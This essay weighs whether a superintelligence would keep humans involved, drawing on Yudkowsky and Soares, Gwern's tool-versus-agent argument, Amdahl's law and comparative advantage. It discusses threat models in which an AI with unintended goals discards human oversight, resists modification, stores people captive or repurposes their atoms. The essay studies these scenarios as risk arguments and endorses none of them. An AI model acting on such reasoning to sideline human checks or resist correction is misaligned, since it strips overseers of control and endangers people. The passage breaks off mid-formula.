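# Would a Superintelligence Keep Humans in the Loop If Humans Are Rarely the Most Efficient Option?

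## The question and its terms

People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether machines far more capable than humans would keep humans involved in their work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think they would not. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of such machines, and Soares is its president. "Happy, healthy, free people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem," they write in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They give two examples, building a power plant and designing an experiment, and say that humans would only slow a superintelligence down in both.

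The book's subtitle is *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, so the claim matters a great deal, and critics have disputed it. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the law and security site Lawfare, treats the book's case as still open. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, lists critiques by the philosophers Joe Carlsmith and Will MacAskill, and another by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Some of the disagreement is about how machines would behave, and some arises because people are answering different questions.

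### Superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at almost every mental task. Chess programs already have such a lead in one game, where the best human player has no real hope of beating them. A superintelligence would have a comparable lead in engineering, law, medicine, persuasion and most other mental work.

Such a system would still have limits. Arbital, an online reference work with many entries on AI, compares it to a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but would destroy a fireproof suit. A superintelligence might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but by Arbital's standard its estimate would be at least as good as that of any person or group, so nobody would have good reason to call that estimate too high.

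Arbital's condition is stronger than "far better at almost everything". Under it, a human checker has, by definition, almost nothing to offer on questions of fact, whereas the looser wording allows for occasional tasks where a person still knows better. Whether there would be any such tasks is then an empirical question.

A person could also slow down a machine that was no more intelligent than they were. The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* lists advantages that AI systems would have over people even at equal intelligence: they think faster, they can learn many things in parallel and merge the results into one mind, and they can copy themselves easily.

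No current system is a superintelligence. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, describes current models in its entry *hyper intelligence* as competent at narrow or broad sets of tasks but dependent on training data that people curate and on computing infrastructure that does not replicate itself. All measurements of people working with AI come from these weaker systems, so they are only indirect evidence about superintelligence.

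### In the loop

A person is in the loop on a task if the work can't go ahead until they have done their part. When someone rebuilds a kitchen, the electrician who runs the cables is in the loop, because the plasterer can't start until she has finished. The building inspector is in the loop too, because nobody can close up the wall until the inspector has looked at the wiring. A neighbour who drops by to admire the tiles is not in the loop, unless somebody stops and changes the plan on his advice.

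The electrician is a *contributor*, a person who does part of the work or gives advice that changes it. The inspector is an *approver*, a person whose consent the work needs before it can continue. A good electrician earns her place by the quality of her wiring. The inspector may pass forty kitchens in a row without changing anything, but requiring his approval can still make sense, because builders take more care when they know someone will look and because somebody has to answer for the result.

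Programmers already face this split. When one of them proposes a change to a shared program, a second person usually reviews it before it is added. The programmer Armin Ronacher wrote in February 2026 that once AI writes the code, changes arrive faster than people can read them, and review becomes the bottleneck. He considers two responses. A project can limit incoming changes, as the open-source project Pi does by automatically closing proposals from anyone its maintainers do not yet trust. Or AI can review the code as well as write it, so that a person sees only what has already passed the strictest check available.

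In that second arrangement, the human reviewer would add little to the quality of the code. Ronacher's reason for keeping one is accountability. He argues that if we still believe a machine cannot be accountable, a human has to be able to understand what the machine made.

The power plant example is mostly about humans as contributors. Even if human engineers would only slow the design, it does not follow that the town should lose its say over where the plant goes. *What is AI superintelligence?*, an article from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, makes the similar general point that a system can be highly automated and still leave people a high level of control. A washing machine, for example, does all of the washing but stops when someone presses the button. This is an easy case because a washing machine has no goals that stopping would interfere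 with.

### Worth as a means and worth for its own sake

Something has *instrumental value* to an agent when it is worth having as a means to some other goal, as an umbrella is to a person who wants to stay dry. It has *terminal value* when the agent values it for its own sake. An old dog that no longer guards the house has terminal value to the family that keeps it. Terminal value depends on the agent, so the same dog might mean nothing to its next owner.

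Yudkowsky and Soares use horses to make the same division. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, they write that after the car arrived, the horse population fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910. A small number of the surviving horses were still useful, and others had owners who happened to love them. On this view, people facing a superintelligence would likewise have to stay useful to the AI, or the AI would have to care about them in particular.

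*Resources for Chapter 5*, the supplement's introduction to this part of the book, addresses each half of that division separately. On instrumental value, it claims that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and on terminal value, that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a small amount. Showing that people would be useful for something therefore addresses only the first claim, just as showing that an AI might care about them addresses only the second.

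### Three questions

The debate tends to run together three questions:

1. Does a person improve the work?

2. Would an AI that could leave the person out choose to include them?

3. Would an AI with no use for people still leave them alive and free?

The power plant example, here with invented figures, shows how the answers can differ. Suppose an AI has designed a plant that will earn $1 million a day. A local engineer wants ten days to review the plans, which would cost $10 million in lost earnings. She has a 1 percent chance of finding a flaw that the AI missed and that would cost $500 million, so her review saves $5 million on average. Her review improves the plant, but an AI that considers only money would still leave her out. It would include her only if her chance of finding the flaw rose above 2 percent.

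This arithmetic doesn't determine what happens to her afterwards. She may go home to a house powered by the new plant, or the AI may want the land her house stands on.

A person can also make the work worse and still have a place in it. A parent who lets a four-year-old stir the batter gets a worse cake, and gets it later, but is glad of the help because the parent values the child's company more than the cake.

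Being useful can also lead to bad treatment. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans have no better way to make eggs than to have chickens lay them. Chickens are indispensable, yet factory farms keep them in miserable conditions because that is the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Farmers have also bred chickens to lay faster and carry more meat, to the point where some cannot walk. So even if a superintelligence needed humans for something, it might have no reason to keep the present humans or let them roam freely.

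An AI could meet one condition of "alive and free" without the other. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky is supposed to have said that, with luck, the machines might keep us as pets. The philosopher Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, takes this as a warning that even a kind superintelligence would be a master, and argues that people should not want to be its pets. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that valued people as relics might preserve their brains or keep only a record of how their atoms were arranged. In *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, they describe an AI that cares about its makers and so keeps them alive against their will. They offer these as illustrations and don't expect any of them in particular. Because an AI could value people in such different ways, anyone who argues that we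 would survive because it valued us also needs to say what it would value us as.

### Whose goals the AI pursues

Efficiency is the ratio of how much an agent achieves of some goal to the resources it uses. Calling people inefficient therefore means little until we know the goal.

An AI might have goals of its own that nobody intended and that have no particular connection to human welfare. For such an AI, "efficient" means achieving those goals as fully as possible with the available time, matter and energy. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that cares about symmetry. Humans have two matching halves and manufacture many car wheels, which are also symmetrical. By the AI's measure, a living person is still a poor use of material, because the same atoms would make more symmetrical objects in some other arrangement. Much of what Yudkowsky and Soares say about efficiency assumes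 an AI with unintended goals like these.

An AI that serves people's goals would measure efficiency differently, because people want to do some things themselves and to have a say in others. A helicopter reaches the summit sooner than a walker, but it isn't an efficient way to go hiking. If the town near the power plant wants to hear the plans and object to them, then the ten-day review is part of the job the town has given the AI, whereas the machine with its own goals would count those ten days as lost time.

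This doesn't put people into every task. Most householders don't want to approve each cable, and an AI that served them well wouldn't ask them to. It also doesn't guarantee that everyone's goals count. In an interview that Robert Wiblin published, MacAskill argues that if several countries wrote an AI's constitution together, the AI would be less likely to be wholly loyal to a single head of state. An AI with that loyalty would serve one person's goals perfectly well, but the rest of humanity might have no part in its work.

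Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a machine serving people's goals is possible in principle. In a note to *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they describe an AI that understands what people mean and wants to do exactly that, so its designers would not have to write out every human preference. They doubt that anyone could build one with present methods, which grow AI systems by training and leave their inner workings largely obscure. They also think it matters more in practice whether an AI would let people modify it after they noticed a mistake. So part of their disagreement with more hopeful writers is about whether anyone is likely to get an AI that serves people's goals, and facts about human efficiency would not settle that.

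### The positions

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a superintelligence could find a better use for whatever resources it would take to include people. One reply is that people would remain worth trading with because of comparative advantage, the economists' idea that a producer who is worse at everything can still be the one who gives up least to make a particular good. Others argue that people catch errors machines miss, so a human and an AI together could do better than either alone, which researchers call synergy. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a self-sufficient AI as one whose mines, factories and robots could maintain and expand themselves with no human labour. Until such an AI exists, AI will depend on people for physical work. And if an AI serves people, its goals come from them, so shutting them out would leave it to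 guess what it was supposed to do.

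## The case that people become a cost

Numbering the steps of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument makes it easier to see which of them carry the weight.

1. For nearly any goal, there are many ways to reach it.
2. A superintelligence can find most of those ways and build whatever they require.
3. Free and healthy people are almost never part of the best way.
4. The AI prefers better ways to worse ones, and it does not value people for their own sake.

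On this view, the AI will almost never have a reason to include people in its work, or to keep them free and healthy for the sake of that work.

Few people would dispute premise 1. Someone who wants a brighter room can light a candle, install a bulb or add a window. Premise 2 concerns superintelligence. A medieval household couldn't make the bulb, even though the laws of physics were the same then. In *Ant-Aligned Humans*, Conitzer thinks it likely that a superintelligence would have options that people could not have imagined. He can't give a direct example, because a person would have had to imagine it, so he asks how ants might have tried to get humans to serve ants' interests. Ants might have thought to ask for crumbs, but could hardly have thought of a ban on pesticides.

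This makes premise 2 hard to test. If nobody can name a more efficient substitute for human judgement in some job, that is only weak evidence that none exists, and it gives no support to the claim that one does.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend premise 3 mostly with examples. Premise 4 combines two claims, and they argue separately for the one about caring. They accept that the argument would not apply to an AI that valued people for their own sake.

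### Symmetry and eggs

Yudkowsky and Soares use their main example to answer people who expect an AI's tastes to include humans by luck. The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber believed that an AI with a taste for simplicity would end up loving humans, because humans are so good at simplifying. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, plans to build an AI that cares above all about truth and curiosity, and expects people to be safe because they discover truths and arouse curiosity. "Truth" is such an attractive word that this reasoning is hard to judge coolly, so the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replaces it with symmetry, which few people feel strongly about.

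The symmetry-loving AI has better uses for a person's atoms, and factories without people would make car wheels faster than we do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the hopeful view to *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humans in pods for heat and electricity, although there are better ways to generate both.

They then grant the optimist an unlikely premise, that the AI has such a peculiar idea of symmetry that only human bodies satisfy it. Even then, the people now alive are not the most symmetrical humans possible, so the AI would do better to clone the most symmetrical person repeatedly or engineer new people. Even if it kept humans of some kind, letting them move around freely would take more resources than storing them in a small space, and the AI could use the resources it saved to make more of them.

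For humans to fare well, the AI's goal has to favour humans over every other arrangement of matter, the humans now alive over any it could breed, and free humans over captive ones. If each condition had an independent one in ten chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be one in a thousand. The conditions aren't quite independent, though, because an AI that cared about the people now alive and what they wanted would meet all three. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this exception, but deny that a goal about something else would produce the same result by accident.

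Even if the optimist is right that people would remain useful, egg-laying hens show how little protection usefulness can give. Farmers need hens, yet they keep overbred birds in cages, as described earlier. Where hens do live better, Yudkowsky and Soares credit people who care about the hens themselves and press farms to change. A wish for cheap eggs will never create that pressure by itself, so somebody with some power has to care at least a little. Cattle farmers may know their animals well, but they still decide which bull mates with which cow, because breeding affects future profits. The need for these animals may also be temporary. Several start-ups are trying to make beef without cows, and if they succeed there will be far fewer cows.

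The comparison fits best where one side can impose its terms. People, unlike hens, can strike, sue or sell to a rival buyer as long as the AI depends on them or a court can bind it. The chicken example assumes that people would lose all bargaining power against a superintelligence, but whether they would is a question about trade.

Much the same argument applies to truth as to symmetry. An AI that wanted to know as many truths as possible could get them by doing endless sums. Even if it preferred the sort of truths that people tend to say, keeping billions of people fed and talking would be an inefficient way to get them.

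### Starting from the pleasant ending

Yudkowsky and Soares also object to how optimists reason. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe people who start with an outcome they like, such as a world where AIs keep us around, and then look for reasons an AI might want it. They think it is better to ask what the AI wants and how it could get more of that using few resources, and only then check whether the answer includes people.

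An AI that values paintings illustrates the difference between the two methods. The optimist observes that humans paint and concludes that humans are safe. The other method is to list the ways the AI could get paintings. It could paint them itself, print variations on existing ones, or keep a few painters and no one else. Keeping eight billion people, most of whom never paint, would be a far less efficient way to get paintings.

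The charge of motivated reasoning is a fair warning, but it doesn't refute any particular proposal for why an AI would want people, so each proposal still needs its own answer. A reason can be good even if someone went looking for it, and pessimists can be just as selective in looking for reasons to expect a bad outcome.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that there are vastly more things an AI could do than build a flourishing human civilisation, so it would have more reasons not to preserve us than to preserve us. This argument is weaker than it looks. In *Counting arguments and AI*, Segyges discusses the old claim that proteins could not have evolved because a protein assembling itself is as unlikely as a tornado assembling a Boeing 747. Mutation is random, but natural selection is not, so the number of possible proteins is a poor guide to which ones evolve. AI training isn't random either,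 so counting the goals an AI might have tells us little until somebody explains how training picks among them. Yudkowsky and Soares do offer an account of training, and their claim that an AI won't care about people depends much more on that than on the number of possible goals. Premise 3 doesn't need the counting argument, since it concerns an AI that already has a goal and is choosing the means.

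### How a person adds cost

The engineer who wants to review the power plant's plans is at lunch when the AI finishes the design at noon, and she opens the file at two. It has 100,000 words, so at 250 words a minute she needs six hours and forty minutes to read it, even without pausing to think. Programmers who work with AI already run into this limit. Ronacher now starts fewer AI agents in parallel than he used to, and Electric's *Amdahl's Law for AI Agents* (2026) quotes his reason: "it's only so much my mind can review!"

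She may also make mistakes. If she misreads a valve's rating and rejects a sound design, the AI has to find her error and explain it to her.

An AI that designs in some other form would also have to write the 100,000-word file just so that she could follow the design. It might have to change the plant as well. A frame built from thousands of struts, each with its own thickness, could be lighter than one built from six standard sizes, but an engineer can check the six sizes by hand. If the AI needs her approval, it may have to choose the heavier frame, and that loss would last for the life of the plant, long after the delay was over.

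The argument from upkeep is less clear-cut. A human body runs on about 100 watts, less than one high-end AI chip draws, so people aren't obviously wasteful with energy by today's standards. But they also need farmland, houses and sleep, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect future AI minds to run on much less energy than a person does. The argument would therefore be stronger for a superintelligence with cheap, efficient hardware than it is for present systems.

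Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, turns several of these costs into a formula. The model treats a job as E small decisions and divides the person's effort into telling the AI what they want, checking its output, correcting its errors and splitting the job into pieces. The total effort H is then

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where ν (the Greek letter nu) is the share of decisions on which the AI can't predict what the person wants, and the other three terms are the costs per decision of checking, correcting and splitting up. One of Liang's simulations has 5,000 decisions. When the AI could infer nothing about the person's wishes, the person spent 1.05 units of effort per decision, or about 5,250 in all. When it could infer 99 percent of them, the figure was 0.06, or about 300 in all. Checking accounted for some 250 of those 300 units. The AI hardly needed to ask anything, yet somebody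 still had to read what it produced.

In this model, as long as the AI needs any help, a job twice as long takes twice as much of the person's effort. Once the AI can handle everything alone, the effort drops suddenly to a small fixed amount. Liang points out that the proportional relationship follows from the model's assumptions, and says the sudden drop is the prediction most likely to be wrong. An AI that learned during a job might need less and less help as the job went on.

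The model also assumes that the AI is trying to do what a person wants. Liang excludes AIs with their own goals, and remarks that such an AI would not need a person to specify anything. That removes most of the reason to involve the engineer. The AI might still want her to catch errors, but it would have to weigh that against all the drawbacks of including her.

### Systems that wait and systems that act

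Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that is free to leave people out of the loop. In an older argument, people remove each other from the loop first, because they gain by it. Gwern Branwen makes this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a response to a safety proposal under which AIs would only give advice and humans would approve and carry out every action. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, had offered Google Maps as the model for such a "tool AI". It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An "agent AI" would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always have an AI display its result instead of acting on it, and that this would make a very capable AI much safer.

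Gwern's first objection is economic. He argues that people ultimately want to be at their destination, not to get good advice about the route. As the machine gets faster, the person who has to approve each step takes up a growing share of the time. In high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second, if a human accounted for half of the delay, speeding up the program could never make the whole process more than twice as fast. A trading firm might then replace the human with an AI that was quicker or cheaper, even if it was worse in many other respects.

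People who stay in the loop may get worse at overseeing the machine. Gwern describes overseers who lose the skill to check it, like drivers who blindly follow the satnav, until they introduce more errors than they fix. He repeats an old joke that the factory of the future will employ a man and a dog, with the dog there to keep the man away from the controls. He also describes the US Air Force struggling to hire enough pilots to oversee its drones, and sees signs that the pressure of work was leading those pilots to approve decisions without scrutiny.

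The second objection is that acting makes a system more intelligent. If a program learning to tell cats from dogs has 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat, it will improve faster if it can ask for more cats than if it has to take what it is given. AlphaGo began by predicting the moves in human Go games, and Gwern credits its rise from professional to superhuman strength to the games it then played against itself. He also gives a short proof that an agent should never do worse than a tool, since it can always choose to only give advice, provided it has enough data to learn when that is best.

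*Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, reaches a similar conclusion by imagining that someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources they have. The AI is one of those resources, and may be the most powerful, so the best plan is likely to involve letting it act. Yudkowsky and Soares add, in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, that AI companies are already trying to build agents because customers want them and it makes business sense.

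Gwern concedes that laws, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop this. One of his own examples, the debacle at the trading firm Knight Capital, shows why they might. He attributes it to such firms being unable to keep many humans in their loops, so losses can mount before anyone works out what went wrong. He also links to Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, noting that Drexler expects narrowly specialized tool AIs to win out economically despite the advantages of agents.

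The economic half of the argument depends on competition. Trading is the extreme case because microseconds are worth money there, whereas a museum that took an extra week to approve a new catalogue would lose very little. A single superintelligence with no rivals would face no market pressure, and would leave people out only if its own goals gave it a reason to. If many AIs were competing, people could lose their place in the work without any AI deciding that they should.

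### The arithmetic of waiting

Gwern's trading example is a case of Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show how much a computer gains from doing many things in parallel. If people hold a share h of the original time, and everything else runs s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, five of them spent waiting for a person, so h is 5 percent. If a machine does the other 95 days' work 100 times faster, that work takes 0.95 days and the whole project takes 5.95, making it about 17 times faster. The person is no slower than before, but waiting for them now takes up 84 percent of the project's time. Even if the machine's work took no time at all, the five days of waiting would remain, so the project could never be more than 20 times faster.

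If the machine takes over the person's part as well, at the same speed, the whole project takes one day. (Gwern's own rule of thumb, that speeding up a step which takes 10 percent of the time can raise output by no more than 10 percent, is slightly low, since 1/0.9 is about 1.11.)

Many projects also include waits that thinking can't shorten, such as waiting for concrete to harden or a crop to grow. Suppose half of the original 100 days was spent waiting like this. The person still takes five days, and the machine speeds up the other 45. The overall speed-up is now about 1.8 with the person and 1.98 without. The table gives the speed-up in each case for slower and faster machines.

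| How much faster the machine works | With the person | Without the person | With the person and a physical wait | With the physical wait only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 | 10 | 1.68 | 1.82 |
| 100 times | 16.8 | 100 | 1.80 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 | 1,000 | 1.82 | 2.00 |

Removing the person lets a very fast machine finish pure thinking work many times faster, but it speeds up the project with the physical wait by only about 10 percent. Similarly, Liang points out that even if an AI designed the perfect drug in seconds, the clinical trials would still take years.

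Some of the waiting in a real project is caused by people rather than by physical limits. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists legal agreements between universities, approvals for access to protected genetic data, hiring, visas and peer review, each of which can take months or years. Chemistry and biology don't require these waits, which exist because people want a say or because people are scarce and slow to train. An AI that ignored human institutions could skip most of them, so the share h in a present-day laboratory may be far above 5 percent. But other limits might tighten. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the difficulty of splitting research into parallel pieces could matter much more once AI makes researchers plentiful.

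The low percentage in the physical case is a little misleading too. With the machine working 100 times faster, the person adds 4.95 days to the project whether or not it also has to wait for concrete to harden. If the power plant will earn $1 million a day, those days cost $4.95 million. In the earlier example the engineer's review saved $5 million on average, so an AI that cared only about money would now have only a slight reason to keep her. If she could read the plans while the concrete hardened, her review would delay nothing and be well worth having, so the order of the work can matter more than the percentage.

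Amdahl's law also leaves out what the person's time achieves. If her five days prevent a fault that would take a year to fix, removing her slows the project. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, says the human's remaining role is increasingly to check, steer and add variety. It warns that producing papers faster is not scientific progress unless the checking keeps up. The checking is therefore necessary, but a superintelligence might have other AIs do it, including minds designed to differ from its own. The argument that people are a cost is strongest where a machine can check as well as a person can.

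### Must the AI always want the best?

Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes write as though the AI would accept only the best option. They say it would keep humanity around only if we were the best way for it to achieve some preference. Read strictly, this applies only to an AI that searches every possibility and picks the best one, which no real system could do.

The argument works with a much weaker assumption. An AI that merely prefers better options will leave people out whenever it knows of one that is better even after accounting for the effort and resources needed to switch. Similarly, a family replacing its old boiler only has to know of a heating system that saves more than it costs to install, not the best one in the world. People have an advantage because they already exist and already run the power stations, while a replacement has to be built. That advantage shrinks as building gets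 easier for the AI, which is why premise 2 matters so much.

An AI that stops at "good enough" is a harder case for this argument. The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of choice satisficing. Say an AI needs 900 megawatts, and the town's old power station, with its staff of forty, supplies 1,000. A satisficing AI can leave the station and its staff alone, while an AI that always sought more would have a reason to replace them. But if an easy way of doing without the staff turned up, the satisficing AI's goal would give it no reason either to keep them or to replace them, since it would have enough power both ways.

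Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would stay satisfied. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* they observe that a diver wants oxygen badly when it runs short and doesn't think about it otherwise. But most people also have some wishes that are never fully met, such as making the world better, so they are never completely satisfied. An AI with many goals would be in the same position if even one of them could always use more resources. Uncertainty could have the same effect. An AI whose only goal was to paint a particular car red could keep trying to become more certain that the car was red, and could build defences in case anyone tried to paint it blue.

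The point about adding up goals is sound, but it doesn't show how strongly the unsatisfied goal would affect what the AI does. An AI might see a tiny benefit in checking the car's colour for the billionth time, but also have a slight preference for leaving people in peace that could outweigh it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think an AI will have such a preference in a form that helps us, so the dispute again depends on the second half of premise 4.

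*Can we just make it lazy?* argues that satisficing AIs "aren't a stable equilibrium." A lazy person who could easily create a hard-working servant might well do so, and a lazy AI might likewise build a harder-working AI or change itself. This shows that a satisficing AI could produce one that never stops, not that it must. But if it had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so on each job, the probability that it would do so at least once in a thousand independent jobs would be about 63 percent.

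*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* considers whether developers could train laziness into an AI so deeply that it lasted. It describes an imagined large international project that penalises the AI in practice problems whenever it does more than a task requires. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the effect would be superficial and would fail once the developers had pushed the AI far enough to cure cancer. They believe that pushing towards a goal is a simpler and more stable way for a mind to plan than pushing a little and taking care not to push too hard. They base this prediction on past research into the problem and don't claim to have proved it. They also expect companies not to try, because lazy AIs would make less money.

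*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, an essay published on the site of the AI safety group Redwood Research, is more hopeful. It says AIs' unintended goals will quite plausibly take few resources to satisfy, and its main candidate is an AI that seeks reward. It argues that developers should consider giving such an AI what it wants, because refusing can needlessly turn a cooperative AI into an adversary. This advice mainly concerns AIs that can't yet overpower their developers, but a superintelligence with the same modest wishes could satisfy them without its developers' help.

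Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI that could be satisfied might endanger people. It might need a whole solar system to be satisfied, or fear that people would build a rival superintelligence. It would also start on Earth, and using up the resources here could be the most direct way to reach more distant ones. They grant that such an AI would give up little by leaving people alone, but it would still need a reason to do so.

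## The case that people would remain worth trading with

Trade could give a superintelligence a reason to keep humans in the loop. If it profited from buying people's work, it would lose that profit by driving them away, even if it had no affection for them. This argument rests on comparative advantage, which economists first used to explain trade between countries.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI and an engineer can each spend their time on designs for power plants or on safety reports.

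| | Designs in an hour | Reports in an hour | Designs given up per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Engineer | 1 | ½ | 2 |

The AI is 1,000 times faster than the engineer at designs and 200 times faster at reports. But in the time it takes to write one report, the AI could make ten designs, while the engineer could make only two. She therefore has the comparative advantage in reports.

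Suppose the AI and the engineer need half a report this hour. If the AI writes it, that takes 18 seconds and leaves time for 995 designs instead of 1,000. The engineer adds one design of her own, for a total of 996. If she writes the half-report instead, the AI makes all 1,000 designs, so together they produce four more.

The engineer and the AI can share those four designs. If they trade at six designs per report, the engineer receives three designs for an hour in which she could have made only one, and the AI gives up three designs for work that would have taken it as long as making five. Both are better off at any rate between two and ten designs per report.

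Her advantage doesn't disappear as the AI improves. If the AI became ten times faster at both jobs, it would still give up ten designs for each report it produced, and her hour would still add four designs. If it became ten times faster at designs alone, it would give up 100 designs for each report, and her hour would add 49.

### Scarce computing power

A lawyer who is also good at accounting still hires an accountant because her hours are limited. An AI can copy itself, so its hours aren't limited in the same way. But the economist Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that every copy needs computing power, which will always be finite and which human brains and muscles don't use.

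Smith imagines an amount of computing power that could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor would produce only $200 in the same hour. Using the AI as a doctor means giving up $2,000 of engineering, so it makes sense to leave the patient to the human, even though the AI would be five times as productive in that job.

This argument works only while computing power stays scarce. If someone could add the same amount for $50, the AI could both do the engineering and see the patient. A patient who could get an appointment worth $1,000 for little more than $50 would choose it over a free appointment worth $200.

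Smith replies to this objection that cheap AI would make society richer, so people would spend more on whatever AI does best, which would raise the cost of using it for anything else. He also cites Rock's law, which says that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as a sign that computing power is hard to expand. He is right that a finite resource always has some next-best use, but this doesn't establish how valuable that use will be. Smith himself claims only that plentiful, well-paid jobs are possible, perhaps likely.

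The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues from history that labour would keep its value. For at least 200 years, he says, workers have received 50 to 60 percent of total income, although machines have taken over almost all the tasks that people did in 1800. Automation made some goods cheaper, and people spent the savings on other things that still took labour. The printing press replaced copying by hand, but readers bought so many more books that far more people could work as authors.

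Tabarrok also responds to the objection that AI is different because it is a general intelligence. Over the past three centuries, population growth and better transport and communications have put the average worker in competition with tens or hundreds of millions more people, many of them better at every task. Wages still rose, because the most capable people could not work on an assembly line and teach at a university at the same time.

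Those competitors were people, though, who took years to raise, needed as much food as anyone else, and couldn't be copied. Each earlier wave of automation also left some essential work that only people could do. An AI that could do all of the essential work would remove the condition the old pattern depended on, so the pattern is weak evidence about what would happen next.

### Why we don't trade with ants

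Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks ants could do useful things for us. She is responding to people who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us and who often point out that we don't trade with ants. In their view, ants obviously have nothing we want, and if they did we could simply take it. But ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chase other insects off crops, carry glue into small cracks, or look for leaks inside a wall. They could also agree to leave our kitchens, which would save us the trouble of killing them.

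Ants would also be cheap to hire. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, and Grace budgets $5 to tempt them away from foraging. Based on how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she estimates that a million ants could move 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner would probably charge more than $5 for the same job, even though sweeping floors is one of the tasks at which ants have the least advantage over us.

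According to Grace, we don't hire ants because we can't talk to them. We can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. An AI and a person could talk to each other. The AI might have many concepts that we could never grasp, but a useful bargain needs very few. For example, an offer to spare ants if they moved elsewhere would help both sides.

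Grace concedes that ants can do many things we can't, whereas people may eventually have no abilities that an AI lacks. We could then be less useful to an AI than ants would be to us if they could talk. She expects that we might keep a number of niche uses for a while, since AI could become very powerful before it surpasses us at everything.

Her argument shows that great differences in power and intelligence don't by themselves make trade pointless, but not that communication leads to trade. People can communicate with horses and sheepdogs well enough to get work out of them, yet they own these animals rather than trade with them. The animals get fed, but they can't bargain over what they receive for their work.

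### The cost of hiring someone

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that break down in conditions too different from those it was meant for. The example of the designs and reports assumes, for instance, that making the deal takes no time or resources. In practice the AI would have a transaction cost, which is the time and resources needed to specify, agree on, wait for and check work done by someone else.

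An hour of the engineer's work adds four designs, which the AI could make in 14.4 seconds. If the AI spends 20 seconds telling her what to write and checking the result, it gives up more than five designs to gain four. Even if it became vastly better at designs, her half-report would save it at most the 18 seconds it would need to write that half itself. If it became ten times faster at both jobs, the gain from her hour would shrink to 1.44 seconds of its time.

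The AI could reduce these costs by spreading them over more hours of work. Ten minutes of training spread over a 40-hour week would take 15 seconds of the AI's time for each hour she works, which is just enough to make hiring her a loss. Over a year of 2,000 hours, it would take only 0.3 seconds per hour. If checking a report took a tenth as long as writing one, that would add 1.8 seconds per hour, and the deal would still save the AI more than 12 seconds per hour. A smaller, cheaper AI might also handle the briefing and checking. Transaction costs need not rule out every trade, but they would rule out short jobs, unusual jobs, and any job where the only way to check the result is to do it again.

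Waiting is a bigger problem. The engineer takes two hours to write a report that the AI could write in 36 seconds. If nothing depends on the report, the AI can keep making designs in the meantime. But if the $1-million-a-day power plant from earlier can't open without it, the wait costs about $83,000, far more than four or five designs could be worth when the AI produces a thousand an hour. Comparative advantage is therefore a better argument that people would have some work than that they would stay in the loop. An AI might buy their reports in bulk when it can wait for them, and write the urgent ones itself.

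### A wage too low to live on

The engineer can earn at most five designs an hour, because if she asked for more, the AI would do better to write the half-report itself. The AI produces five designs in 18 seconds, so if an hour of its work costs $1,000, her hour is worth at most $5. If competition brings the AI's price down to $100 an hour, she can earn at most 50 cents an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in reports, but she may not earn enough to buy food.

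*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the same point about whole economies: some human labour can stay valuable while wages collapse and most of the gains go to the owners of capital. Matthew Barnett gives the argument a more exact form in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. By AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, he means technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones. He starts from a standard formula for total output Y, here with T for the level of technology:

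Y = T × L^a × K^b × W^c

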